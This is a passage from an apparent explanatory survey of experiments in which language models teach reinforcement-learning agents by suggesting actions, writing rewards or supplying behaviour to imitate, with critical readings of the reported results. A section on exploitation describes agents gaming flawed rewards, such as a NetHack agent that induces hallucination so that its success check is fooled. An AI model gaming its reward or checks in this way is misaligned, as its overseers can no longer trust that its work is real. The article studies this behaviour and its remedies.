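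Rules like these can look sensible and still fail. In the condensed version that Kadkol and Wong print for the unlocking task, the rule for opening a locked door comes before the rule for picking up the key, and it doesn't check whether the student has the key. A student that followed only these rules could reach the locked door without the key and keep trying to open it until time ran out.

### Following, masking and correcting

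The simplest way to use a suggestion is to follow it with a probability that falls during training. Toral and Lazebnik's students follow the teacher at step τ with probability

p(τ) = 1 − 0.9 · τ/θ

until step θ, and with probability 0.1 from then on. In Snake, θ is 1,000 and training lasts 8,000 steps. The student therefore follows the teacher on every step at first, on about half of the steps around step 500, and on about 16% of steps over the whole run.

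Kadkol and Wong build the model's advice into ε-greedy exploration. Their student follows the model's rules with probability ε/2, acts at random with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes the action with its highest Q estimate. As ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, the share of steps that follow the rules falls from 25% to 2.5%. The random moves also free the student when the rules send it in circles.

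Toral and Lazebnik use the same scheme with PPO and A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. They update these students as if the students had chosen the teacher's moves themselves, the error illustrated by the earlier door example.

Masking removes some of the student's options and lets it choose among the rest. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the language model marks which actions are relevant to a goal, and the program stores the result so it doesn't have to query the model again for the same goal. If there are several candidate goals, an action stays available if it is relevant to any of them. In the key-and-door task, the goal "fetch the key" would rule out "open". An untrained student would then choose each of the four remaining actions with probability 0.25, instead of each of five with probability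 0.2. Adding the goal "open the door" would make "open" available again. The mask weakens during training, so the student can eventually try an action that the model wrongly excluded.

For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the teacher can also add a correction to the student's choice. If a student driving a car proposes an acceleration of −0.1 and the teacher's correction is 0.8, the car accelerates at 0.7, and the replay memory stores 0.7 as the action taken. The correction can be small where the student already does well, whereas following the teacher replaces the student's action.

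### Three small teachers in three games

Toral and Lazebnik tested three algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) in each of the three games. The teachers were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Vicuna with 13 billion and DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion. Each student trained with or without reuse of stored advice, and every result comes from three runs. According to the abstract, teaching significantly sped up convergence, and final performance stayed comparable.

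The score behind this conclusion is the area under a normalised learning curve. Toral and Lazebnik rescale training time to run from 0 to 1, and rescale reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in any run of the same game. A student whose rescaled reward is 0 for the first quarter of training and 1 afterwards scores 0.75. A student whose reward stays at 0.75 throughout gets the same score, so the score can't distinguish fast learning from a high starting level.

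The curves plot the reward collected during training, when the teacher picks some of the moves. At the beginning it picks all of them. A competent teacher can therefore raise the reward even if the student learns nothing from it.

Even by this measure, the averages don't support the abstract. Unaided students averaged 0.581, compared with 0.606 for students with DeepSeek-R1, 0.580 with Vicuna and 0.543 with Llama. Only the DeepSeek-R1 average is above the unaided one, and it covers just two of the nine combinations of game and algorithm. Each score below is the mean of the results with and without reuse.

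| Game and algorithm | Unaided | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, DQN | 0.622 | 0.550 | 0.652 | 0.614 |
| Blackjack, PPO | 0.535 | 0.490 | 0.582 | – |
| Blackjack, A2C | 0.605 | 0.516 | 0.606 | – |
| Connect Four, DQN | 0.707 | 0.695 | 0.669 | – |
| Connect Four, PPO | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.736 | – |
| Connect Four, A2C | 0.545 | 0.449 | 0.524 | – |
| Snake, DQN | 0.370 | 0.398 | 0.469 | 0.597 |
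| Snake, PPO | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.475 | – |
| Snake, A2C | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.501 | – |

Unaided DQN averaged 0.496 in the two combinations where DeepSeek-R1 taught, so the gain over the same combinations without a teacher is about 0.11. All of it comes from Snake, since DeepSeek-R1 made no real difference in Blackjack. Unaided DQN in Snake had the lowest score of any baseline. With DeepSeek-R1's help, DQN did about as well there as unaided A2C.

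Counting versions with reuse separately, 15 of the 40 taught configurations beat their own baseline. Six of those 15 are DQN in Snake, where every teacher helped. Teaching raised the score in 9 of the other 34. These results don't clearly show the bias that affects policy-gradient students. A2C's gain in only 1 of 12 configurations would fit it, but PPO has the same problem and gained in 5 of 12, while DQN outside Snake gained in only 3 of 10. With three runs each, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

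The program stores each piece of advice with the state it was given for and can repeat it up to three times when the student returns to that state. Reuse saves queries but didn't consistently improve learning. The score rose in 10 of the 20 matched pairs and fell in the other 10, with an average change of about +0.003.

Toral and Lazebnik also suggest that larger models teach better, but the correlation between model size and score was 0.24 and not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Size would account for only about 6% of the variation. The three models also differ in other ways. For example, DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers.

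*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It trains two language models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and TinyLlama with 1.1 billion, on the same expert demonstrations, then uses each model's preferred actions as a soft guide in a PPO student's loss. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the larger model was the better teacher, and students guided by the smaller one sometimes did worse than unaided PPO. Overall, the success rate was 15.2% with the larger model and 2.7% with PPO alone. However, the unaided student had no access to the demonstrations, so the language model's own knowledge may explain only part of the gain.

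### When the teacher already has the solution

GuidedSAC, by Ma and colleagues, achieves much stronger results. An advisor model (Qwen3-VL-Plus) determines when to intervene, within a training period that Ma and colleagues set, and a coder model (Qwen3-Max) writes the rules. The advisor receives images and recent states, and its output specifies what the coder should change.

GuidedSAC was first tested on four small tasks, with the program's action replacing the student's: Blackjack, a walk along a cliff edge (CliffWalking), a slippery frozen lake with holes (FrozenLake), and a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger (Taxi). It was compared with RND, ICM and E3B, which give a student extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and it reached the highest reward on all four tasks. Seeking novelty didn't always help. E3B slowed learning in CliffWalking, where random moves soon find the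 route anyway.

In CliffWalking and Taxi, the coder wrote the optimal rules at the start, and GuidedSAC converged almost at once. No policy can beat that program, so the student's learning adds nothing to performance. Training only turns the program into a network that makes the same moves, which is of little use to someone who can run the program directly. The result shows that a student can absorb a good policy quickly, but it is not evidence that guidance helps a student explore. GuidedSAC was given a solution that the comparison methods had to find. Both tasks are also standard teaching examples, so the model has probably seen solutions to them in its training text.

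MountainCar, the hill-climbing task, is a similar case. Plain SAC learned to stand still, because accelerating reduces reward and it never found the top. With RND, the student first succeeded after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC received help from step 50,000 to 53,000 and scored well as soon as the help began. Snapshots of its policy show that it kept rocking the car after the rules were switched off, so the student had learned the strategy. But the rule it learned, to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, is short and well known.

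In MountainCar, Ma and colleagues also set the timing of interventions by hand instead of leaving it to the advisor's judgement. Starting at step 5,000 worked better than starting at 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000. Among durations from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, moderate ones worked best. After a very short intervention, the student's own poor attempts soon outnumber the guided steps in the replay memory. A very long intervention keeps an already competent student from trying anything better.

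The humanoid task is a better test because a few rules can't solve it. A simulated robot with 17 joints has to learn to walk, and the teacher adds corrections to the student's joint movements. GuidedSAC's reward rose sharply after about 700,000 steps and eventually passed that of SAC, both with and without RND. Plain SAC often learned to balance on one leg and make small, rapid hops, while GuidedSAC learned to run on both legs.

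The people who wrote the prompt deserve some credit for the gait, because they instructed the advisor to make sure that both legs swing in a sinusoidal motion before giving any other advice. Ma and colleagues' plot marks interventions only between 700,000 and 800,000 steps. If the plot is right, the guided student had no help before then, so guidance can't have caused its slow start, which they attribute to poor balance even with help.

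### Rough guidance for simulated robots

*CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers that clearly could not solve the task. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 wrote control programs of fewer than 100 lines for three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. The programs used in the study scored 408, 225 and 382 respectively, while trained expert policies scored about 3,245, 3,965 and 5,241.

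CAMEL masks out actions outside a range centred on the program's action. If the program sets a joint to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the student may choose anything from 0.2 to 0.8. This leaves about 30% of each joint's range, or under 3% of all possible actions for Hopper's three joints together. The student's network receives the limits as part of its input, so it can learn to act both with and without them. The probability that the mask applies falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. The student learns with TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

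Zhao and colleagues ran ten seeds and tested the students every 1,000 steps with the mask switched off, so their results measure what the student can do alone, unlike Toral and Lazebnik's scores. In Ant, students with the language model's program did about as well as students whose mask followed the expert policy. In Hopper, they did better than unaided TD3 but worse than students with the expert mask. In Walker2d, where the program could only stand or tilt over, they did about as well as unaided TD3.

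A control experiment helps explain the lack of harm. When Zhao and colleagues centred the mask on random actions, students with a fading mask still ended close to the baseline. Students whose mask never faded, and whose networks didn't receive the limits, failed to learn a useful policy. Fading seems to limit the damage from a bad teacher, but the control changed both features at once, so it can't separate their effects.

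A program's score was a poor guide to its value as a teacher. The model wrote five candidate programs for each robot, and people chose one after watching videos. They never chose the one with the highest return. A Hopper program can earn 1,000 by standing still, which teaches the student nothing about moving forward, while an unsteady hop earns less but demonstrates some of the right movement. This selection step probably helped CAMEL a good deal, so the system still depends on someone who can recognise promising movement.

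Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with a PPO-trained student that has stopped improving. GPT-4o reads records of the student's episodes, picks out the states where the choice of action matters most and suggests a better action for each. The program stores these corrections in a table. When the student reaches a listed state during further training, it takes the stored action instead of its own.

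With corrected actions alone, the average return rose from 3,572 to 3,842 in Hopper, from 3,640 to 3,804 in Walker2d and from 5,865 to 6,024 in Ant. The starting figures appear to belong to the student before its extra training, so part of the rise may come from training for longer. RICE, a refinement method without a language model, is a fairer comparison, and the corrections gave returns about 2% higher than RICE on each robot. In the video game Pong, the score rose from 0.3 to 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, too small a difference to count as a gain. Extra reward from the language model at the same states helped more than corrected actions on all four tasks, and using both helped most.

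It's also unclear how often the robot students used the table. A robot's state consists of many continuous numbers and almost never repeats exactly, so a table of individual states is useful only if some rule matches similar states.

### Flawed rules and occasional advice in grid worlds

Advice helped most in Kadkol and Wong's experiments, which are also the closest to the key-and-door task. Their students learned to reach a goal, to unlock a door, to unlock it and fetch a box from the next room, and to do the same with an obstacle in front of the door. They received a reward only at the end. On the three tasks with objects, unaided DQN received almost no reward for most of training, while guided students improved early. The results are averages over five seeds.

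They then damaged the advice on purpose. For the box-fetching task, they began with an optimal set of rules from the language model, covering eight sub-skills, and replaced one or two of these with random moves. The student followed the damaged rules while exploring. It began with a network that already estimated which states were promising but had no preference among actions.

Replacing the rule for picking up the key or opening the door with random moves made little difference. The damaged rules still earned about 0.88 by themselves, because a student next to the key soon picks it up by chance, and the guided student reached about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps. Replacing the rule for walking to the box did much more harm. The rules then earned only about 0.2 by themselves. The student still reached a return near 0.9, far above its teacher's, but needed about two million steps, almost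 the whole of training. When the rules for walking to the door and to the box were both replaced, the student's return levelled off around 0.6. Unaided DQN stayed near zero throughout.

Every guided student also had a network trained beforehand on the teacher's behaviour, so these gains don't come from following advice alone. That starting point made a large difference. When the network had learned to value the teacher's own actions, students with the same damaged rules started well, collapsed to near zero between 500,000 and one million steps, and in most cases recovered only partly by two million. The designers also supplied the rules with ready-made commands such as "go to the key" and with the full state of the grid, whereas the student saw only the area in front of it.

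Shihab and colleagues got far less encouraging results with two small teachers, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Students had 60 episodes to learn to walk to an object named in an instruction. When the object was alone in the room, unaided students had an average return of 0.093, while students that queried the teacher at every opportunity had only about 0.056. When there were also distracting objects, constant advice cut the average return from 0.124 to about 0.06. A student that mostly follows a weak teacher's advice gets roughly the return the teacher would get, regardless of how much the student is learning.

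The same teachers helped somewhat when the student rarely consulted them. The selective system described earlier, which gained about 0.03 on the first task, made only about 2% as many queries as constant advice. It queried almost as often on the second task, where it brought no measurable gain.

Shihab and colleagues tested whether the system timed its queries well by giving other students the same number of queries, either at random times or all at the start of training. The system's timing beat random timing in only one of four combinations of task and model. It did not clearly beat advice at the start, the simplest of Torrey and Taylor's rules from 2013, in any of them. When training on the first task continued to 500 episodes, the advantage over unaided students shrank to 0.016, with a margin of error of 0.022.

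## Experiments in which the language model supplies the reward

Supplying rewards is often easier for a language model than suggesting actions, because it only has to recognise progress rather than work out how to do the task. But its mistakes are harder to correct. A student can learn from experience that a suggested action was bad, but it relies on rewards to judge its actions, so a bad reward distorts what it learns.

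Researchers have built such rewards in three ways, which differ mainly in when the language model is used. A judge is a language model that scores the student's behaviour during training. On the key-and-door task, it might be told that the student has picked up the key and asked whether this counts as progress. For a preference-based reward, the model compares pairs of events before training, such as picking up the key and bumping into a wall, and a small network learns to score events to match the model's preferences. A coded reward is a program that the model writes before training, for example one that gives a reward of 0.1 when the student first holds the key. The student then trains with this program, without further calls to the language model.

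### A language model as judge

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 as a judge. Before training, a user describes the desired behaviour in words or with a few examples. After each episode, a program builds a prompt from a description of the task, the user's description or examples, a text account of the episode and a question about whether the student behaved as the user wanted. The program turns GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

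The method suits goals that are hard to write as a formula. In the Ultimatum Game, another player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the student accepts or rejects the offer. Simulated users followed rules such as rejecting anything below 30%, but the prompt contained only examples of their choices. With ten examples, a small supervised network was about as accurate as GPT-3 on new offers. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the network, which could not take the explanation as input, did much worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy also fell by about 32%.

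In a harder task, the student bargained with a partner over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and the user wanted a particular style, such as stubborn or competitive. Given three explained examples, GPT-3 labelled 90% of negotiations correctly, compared with 50% for the supervised network. Students trained on GPT-3's labels then showed the right style in 80% of tests, compared with 33% for those trained on the network's labels and 84% for those trained on the true reward. These are averages over four styles and three seeds.

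Labelling accuracy can be a misleading measure of a judge. For the "versatile" style, which means never repeating a proposal, the supervised network roughly matched GPT-3's accuracy by answering "no" 96% of the time, which gives a student little to learn from. In a set of simple two-player games, the judge had to pick out the outcomes that met a goal such as equality. GPT-3's labels were right only 61% of the time, but 88% of the students' choices met the goal, because a student needs to find only one acceptable outcome.

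Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a style and label three examples. The resulting students scored 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.6 for students trained on reversed labels. The reversed students are a weak baseline because they had learned the opposite style.

When the language model judges whole episodes, its rewards define the student's goal but don't help the student reach it for the first time. For example, if the student is meant to negotiate stubbornly but never does so in early episodes, all of those episodes earn zero reward. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* with ELLM, a system that rewards the student for reaching small goals along the way. They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

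At each step, a program prompts Codex, a language model for writing code, with a description of the student's surroundings, and Codex suggests what to do next, such as chopping a tree. Another program describes what the student has just done, and a small language model converts the suggestion and this description into vectors. If the cosine similarity of the vectors, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold, the goal counts as reached and the student receives the similarity as its reward. The student can be rewarded for each goal only once per episode.

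Without any reward from the game, ELLM students unlocked about six of its achievements per episode. Students rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and students given a perfect list of sensible goals unlocked about nine. About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but almost a third of the goals that earned a reward violated common sense.

The test favoured a teacher with common sense, because Du and colleagues had replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with many specific ones, including useless ones such as "eat zombie" that a language model can easily rule out. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a crafting table.

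Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the students received no reward for learning this important skill. The effect of such omissions is clearer in a second environment, where a robot tidies a house. The program asked GPT-3 whether each object belonged in each place. GPT-3 recognised wrong places at least 87% of the time in all four test rooms, but its accuracy on right places ranged from 50% to 87.5%. While training on its answers, students did much better than the comparison students only in the two rooms where GPT-3 recognised right places most accurately.

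Du and colleagues then trained students on specific Crafter tasks with the tasks' own rewards. Continuing to train the ELLM student's network worked poorly, perhaps because the rewards had changed so much. Training a new student and letting the ELLM student choose half of its exploratory actions worked better. ELLM was the only method that achieved some success on all seven tasks, though results varied widely between seeds.

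### Learning a reward from preferences

ELLM queries a language model throughout training, while *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) makes all its queries at the start. *Motif* uses NetHack, a difficult dungeon game that generates new levels for each game and shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10–20% of its screens.

Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from games played by existing students and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters summarised what it knew about NetHack, analysed both messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. A small network then learned a score r for each message. Its training assumes that the model prefers message 1 to message 2 with probability

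P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

and adjusts the scores to make the model's actual choices as likely as possible. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, correspond to a preference of 88%. When the model chose neither message, training pulls the two scores together.

Before the student receives a score, the program sets it to zero if it is below the median, because small differences between dull messages are mostly noise. The program also divides the score by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the second appearance is worth an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh. Without this division, students got stuck in endless loops. The student kept seeking armour and weapons because the language model scored them highly, although this version of the task gave it no action for using them.

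Students trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than students trained on the score itself, and combining both rewards worked best. On two tasks that give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth dungeon level, Motif's students made clear progress, while students trained on the task's reward never succeeded, with or without an added novelty reward. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, students with the novelty reward ended up doing better than Motif's. All results are averages over ten seeds.

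In a control experiment, Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value. Students did not come close to Motif's results, so the gain depended on the model's choices and not only on the messages. A language model may also be able to teach a game that it cannot play. When the researchers had one play the game directly, it made no progress, though they did not spend much effort on the prompt.

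Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of Motif's success to rewards that anticipate later benefits. Opening a door gains nothing in itself, but the language model ranks the message about it highly because doors lead to new rooms. The student is therefore rewarded as soon as it opens the door and doesn't have to learn from a much later reward that doing so was useful. These rewards resemble the potentials in the shaping theorem, but Motif's formula lacks the terms that cancel, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

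Some of the knowledge came from outside the model. The messages came from ten students that had each trained for a billion steps to maximise the score, so the messages already covered a good deal of the game. The standard prompt also listed killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs as signs of good play. Without that hint, students still did well but scored lower. A prompt that favoured gold led students to collect about twice as much of it, and one that favoured combat led to 2.5 times as many kills. Success at reaching the third level rose steadily as model size increased from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

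Later systems remove the separate collection stage. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes ONI, a 2024 system in which a language model ranks messages on a separate server while the student trains. The reward network can then learn from situations the student reaches. In another system, RL-VLM-F, a model that can read images compares pairs of images instead of messages and chooses the image in each pair that is closer to the goal.

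### Rewards written as code

Robots rarely produce messages that a language model can compare, but their simulators expose exact positions and speeds. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of these variables in Python, a list of useful functions and a goal such as "push the chair to the marked position". GPT-4 returned a reward function, and a program ran it and sent any error message back for correction. This cut the share of functions with such errors from 10% to nearly zero, but it does not detect functions that run correctly and reward the wrong thing.

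Xie and colleagues trained students on 17 simulated robot-arm tasks, using rewards written by either GPT-4 or experts. On 13 of the tasks, students with GPT-4's rewards learned about as well as, or better than, those with the experts' rewards. The team had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the expert rewards, which if anything favoured the experts.

After seeing an example from another task, GPT-4 wrote reward code for lifting a cube in clear stages, with conditions that separated approaching, grasping and lifting. Without an example, it tended to add all the terms together, which usually worked less well. A sum can reward a student for raising its gripper even when the gripper is empty.

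Text2Reward relies on the first program or on a person to improve it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the improvement with a search:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a sentence about the task, then writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A separate student trains with each candidate, and the system measures how well it does by the task's own score.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, along with a record of how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training.
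4. It writes 16 new versions. The search runs for five rounds, and Ma, Liang and colleagues repeated it five times per task.

One task can therefore require 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs. This is practical only in a very fast simulator.

According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka's rewards were at least as good as the experts' on all nine tasks from one collection and 15 of 20 from another, or 24 of 29 in total. The average improvement was 52%. The experts' rewards did not go through a comparable search, so the comparison is between GPT-4 with several hundred training runs and a single finished design.

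Both the search and the feedback contributed to Eureka's results. Two rounds of 16 candidates gave better rewards than a single round of 32. When GPT-4 was given only the task score and not the separate parts of the reward, the average result on the first nine tasks fell by 28.6%. With the older GPT-3.5, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the experts on most of those nine tasks.

A November 2025 study by Cardenoso and Caarls shows how much the results depend on repeating the search. They ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks with a small newer model, GPT-4.1 nano. They also ran their own system, LEARN-Opt, which doesn't need the simulator's code or a task score. Its language model reads a description of the robot and writes three programs that evaluate the trained students and vote on the best candidate reward. Each search trained students on 40 candidate rewards. They then tested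 each final reward by training new students with four unused seeds.

| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
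| Four-legged Ant: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Robot arm: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

With both systems, the average search produced a worse reward than the hand-written one on every task. The best of ten searches beat the hand-written reward on four of the five tasks. These results are closer to the original Eureka results than they may seem, because ten searches of 40 candidates take 400 training runs, the same number as in the original. Someone who can run only one search will probably get a worse reward than an expert would write.

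Even the best-of-ten figures are somewhat optimistic. Cardenoso and Caarls chose each winner by its score on the same four seeds that they report, so luck raised the winning scores. Eureka's lead on the humanoid task, 5.90 against 5.79, is far smaller than the variation between seeds. The selection also weakens the claim that LEARN-Opt needs no human measure of success, because Cardenoso and Caarls used one to pick the best of ten searches, though not within each search. When they supplied the measure during the search as well, the average speed in Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the hand-written reward.

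Newer models did not remove this variation. Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with six models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families, and with almost all of them the average reward was still worse than the hand-written one. Only the combination of GPT-4.1 nano writing the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1 mini evaluating them beat the hand-written reward on the humanoid task. These are mostly small, cheap models from 2025, so the results don't show how well a much stronger model would do in a single search.

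### When the student exploits the reward

During training, a student tries many thousands of behaviours and repeats those that get high reward. If the reward is wrong in a few places, the student is likely to find them.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied this with vision-language models, which turn images and text into comparable vectors. As in ELLM, the reward depended on how similar the student's behaviour was to an instruction. They tested two rewards in the original Crafter, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a long task in a grid world. Pixl2R was based only on the current image, while a variant of ELLM with fixed instructions written by experts was based on changes over time.

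Neither similarity reward beat plain PPO on any of the three tasks. Students trained with them scored 49% and 41% lower on average than a student rewarded for novelty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the student had to grab a key and leave the room, it received rewards for falling off cliffs.

Similarity is a poor test of success because two descriptions can share most of their words and mean different things. The reward models gave high scores to behaviour that completed only half of an instruction, performed the steps in the wrong order or did what the instruction forbade. A student told to pick up a tool and fix a machine could earn a reward just for picking up the tool.

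Huang and colleagues also compared false rewards with missing ones. Starting from a perfect reward function, they either removed some of the correct rewards or added one-off rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations. The false rewards did more harm. The comparison is uneven because the false rewards covered a percentage of the whole map, which has many more locations than the few that deserve a reward. Even so, the result fits how agents learn. Golowich and Moitra showed that underrating a good action can be worse than overrating a bad one, but in their setting the agent tries the overrated action and finds that it yields little reward. With a false reward, the agent receives the reward each time it comes back, which reinforces the mistake.

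This may also explain why ELLM performed fairly well despite false rewards. Du and colleagues replaced its exact descriptions of events with captions from a trained model, which often described achievements that had not happened. Performance dropped but remained reasonable. ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode, and the model captioned only actions that had succeeded.

BiMI, the remedy Huang and colleagues propose, works in a similar way. It sets a high similarity threshold from examples of correct behaviour and gives a fixed reward once, when the student passes the threshold. It subtracts from this reward the share of recent steps on which the instruction appeared to be fulfilled. If the student appears to be climbing a ladder on 30% of recent steps, the reward for doing so falls from 1 to 0.7.

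BiMI improved the average score by 67% for Pixl2R and by 22% for the ELLM variant. Most of the gain came from the grid world, where Pixl2R's score tripled. In Crafter, BiMI made both rewards worse, and on all three tasks it still did worse than the novelty reward alone. Combining BiMI with the novelty reward gave mixed results:

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Grid world | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
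| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The combination clearly beat novelty only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, it did worse than even plain PPO.

Coded rewards measure positions exactly, so they avoid this kind of misreading, but they can still reinforce a side effect, as when the pickup bonus made repeatedly picking up and dropping the key the best strategy. Code can also look sensible and do nearly the opposite of what its variable names suggest. Ma, Liang and colleagues give an example from Eureka's search for a reward to train a robot hand to turn an object. It includes a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty is 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5, but it shrinks as the object spins faster. At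 1.5 it is only about 0.001, so a student that exceeds the limit can avoid nearly all of the penalty by speeding up.

Eureka's search partly protects against such errors because it ranks candidate rewards by the task's own score. A reward that keeps the student busy with the key would rank below one that leads it to the goal. But the search can't correct a flaw in the task score. When the score was running speed, Eureka's humanoid learned a fast but less stable gait. Ma, Liang and colleagues then replaced the automatic feedback with a person's comments on the gait. The new student ran a little slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait.

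Text2Reward also uses human comments. Its four-legged robot lay down on the wrong side because the instruction didn't specify which side, and a single comment fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100% when the first version of the reward code was fairly good, but helped much less when it was poor. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, although they looked only at videos and learning curves, not the code.

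Another way to prevent exploitation is to have the model supply a potential, so that the shaping theorem applies. In 2024, Bhambri and colleagues did this with plans written by a language model. For the key-and-door task, a plan might be to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. The potential could start at 0, rise to 1/3 once the student has the key and to 2/3 once the door is open, and return to 0 when the episode ends. If the plan contains a pointless step, the student may waste time on it early in training, but the best policy stays the same.

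Flaws can also appear when a designer combines two rewards that each seem reasonable. One of Motif's NetHack tasks rewards the student for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Students given both the task's reward and Motif's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, while earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no real progress. But these students almost never left the first level. They waited for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. If the student stayed near a monster without attacking and survived, the monster sometimes looked like the oracle, and the program that checks for success counted the task as completed.

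Students trained on the task's reward alone never learned this trick. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the student learned new skills from Motif's reward and could then use them to exploit the loophole in the task. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition".

The researchers closed the loophole by counting success only when the student was not hallucinating. Students with both rewards still found the real oracle in some games, but less often than they had found the false one. Even with the loophole open, rewording the prompt for Llama 2 led students to go down into the dungeon to look for the oracle. The new prompt meant almost the same as the old one, so a designer could not have predicted which would lead students to exploit the loophole.

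## Experiments in which the student imitates the language model

In these experiments, the language model shows the student what to do, either by performing the task or by naming the action it would take, and the student learns to act the same way. Unlike a student trained on the model's rewards, an imitating student does not have to discover good behaviour for itself or wait to succeed by chance. But it also copies the model's mistakes, so the main question is whether it later learns to correct them.

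### Three ways to use a teacher's behaviour

The designer can put episodes played by the language model, or by a program it wrote, into the student's replay memory. An off-policy learner such as DQN learns only what the steps in these episodes were worth, so strictly speaking it doesn't imitate them. If every recorded episode failed, the memory holds no reward and the student learns nothing about how to reach the goal.

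Pretraining uses the same teacher episodes before the student takes its first step. The student's network can learn action values from them, or it can learn to predict the teacher's action in each state (behavioural cloning). Cloning works even if no recorded episode reached the goal, but the data covers only the states the teacher visited. If the teacher walked straight to the key and the student makes one wrong turn, the student is in a state the data doesn't cover and has to guess its next move.

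Kickstarting uses an imitation loss to train the student to match the teacher in states that the student reaches by itself during training. The designer usually reduces the loss's weight, λ, gradually. The method dates from 2018, when the teachers were trained agents.

### LLM4Teach

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the trained agent with a language model. Their system, LLM4Teach, minimises

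L = L_PPO + λ · D(π_T, π),

where L_PPO is the usual PPO loss and D is the divergence between the teacher's policy π_T and the student's policy π, averaged over the states the student visits. D is either the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The student chooses every action itself, so PPO's ratio ρ stays valid and the bias that arises when a teacher picks the moves doesn't occur.

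The loss needs a probability for each action, but a language model produces text. Zhou and colleagues bridge the gap with options, which are ready-made skills: explore, go to, pick up, drop and open. A program describes what the student sees, such as a red key, a blue key and a blue door. The prompt asks the model to summarise the scene, reason about it and choose an option. The program sends the same prompt several times and counts the answers, so if six replies out of ten choose "go to the red key", that option gets a probability of 0.6. With an open model, the program can instead read the probabilities of the relevant words directly. The teacher's policy is then

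π_T(a | s) = Σ P(k | s) · π_k(a | s),

summed over the options k, where P(k | s) is the probability that the model chooses option k and π_k is that option's own policy. In the grid worlds, each option always picks a single move, so a move's probability is the combined probability of all the options that would make it.

The language model only decides which option to use. "Go to" plans a path to the object with a standard search algorithm, and "explore" scans the room row by row.

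In the grid worlds, λ falls linearly from 10 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 training iterations. It stays at 0.1 until iteration 2,000 and then drops to zero.

### One update worked by hand

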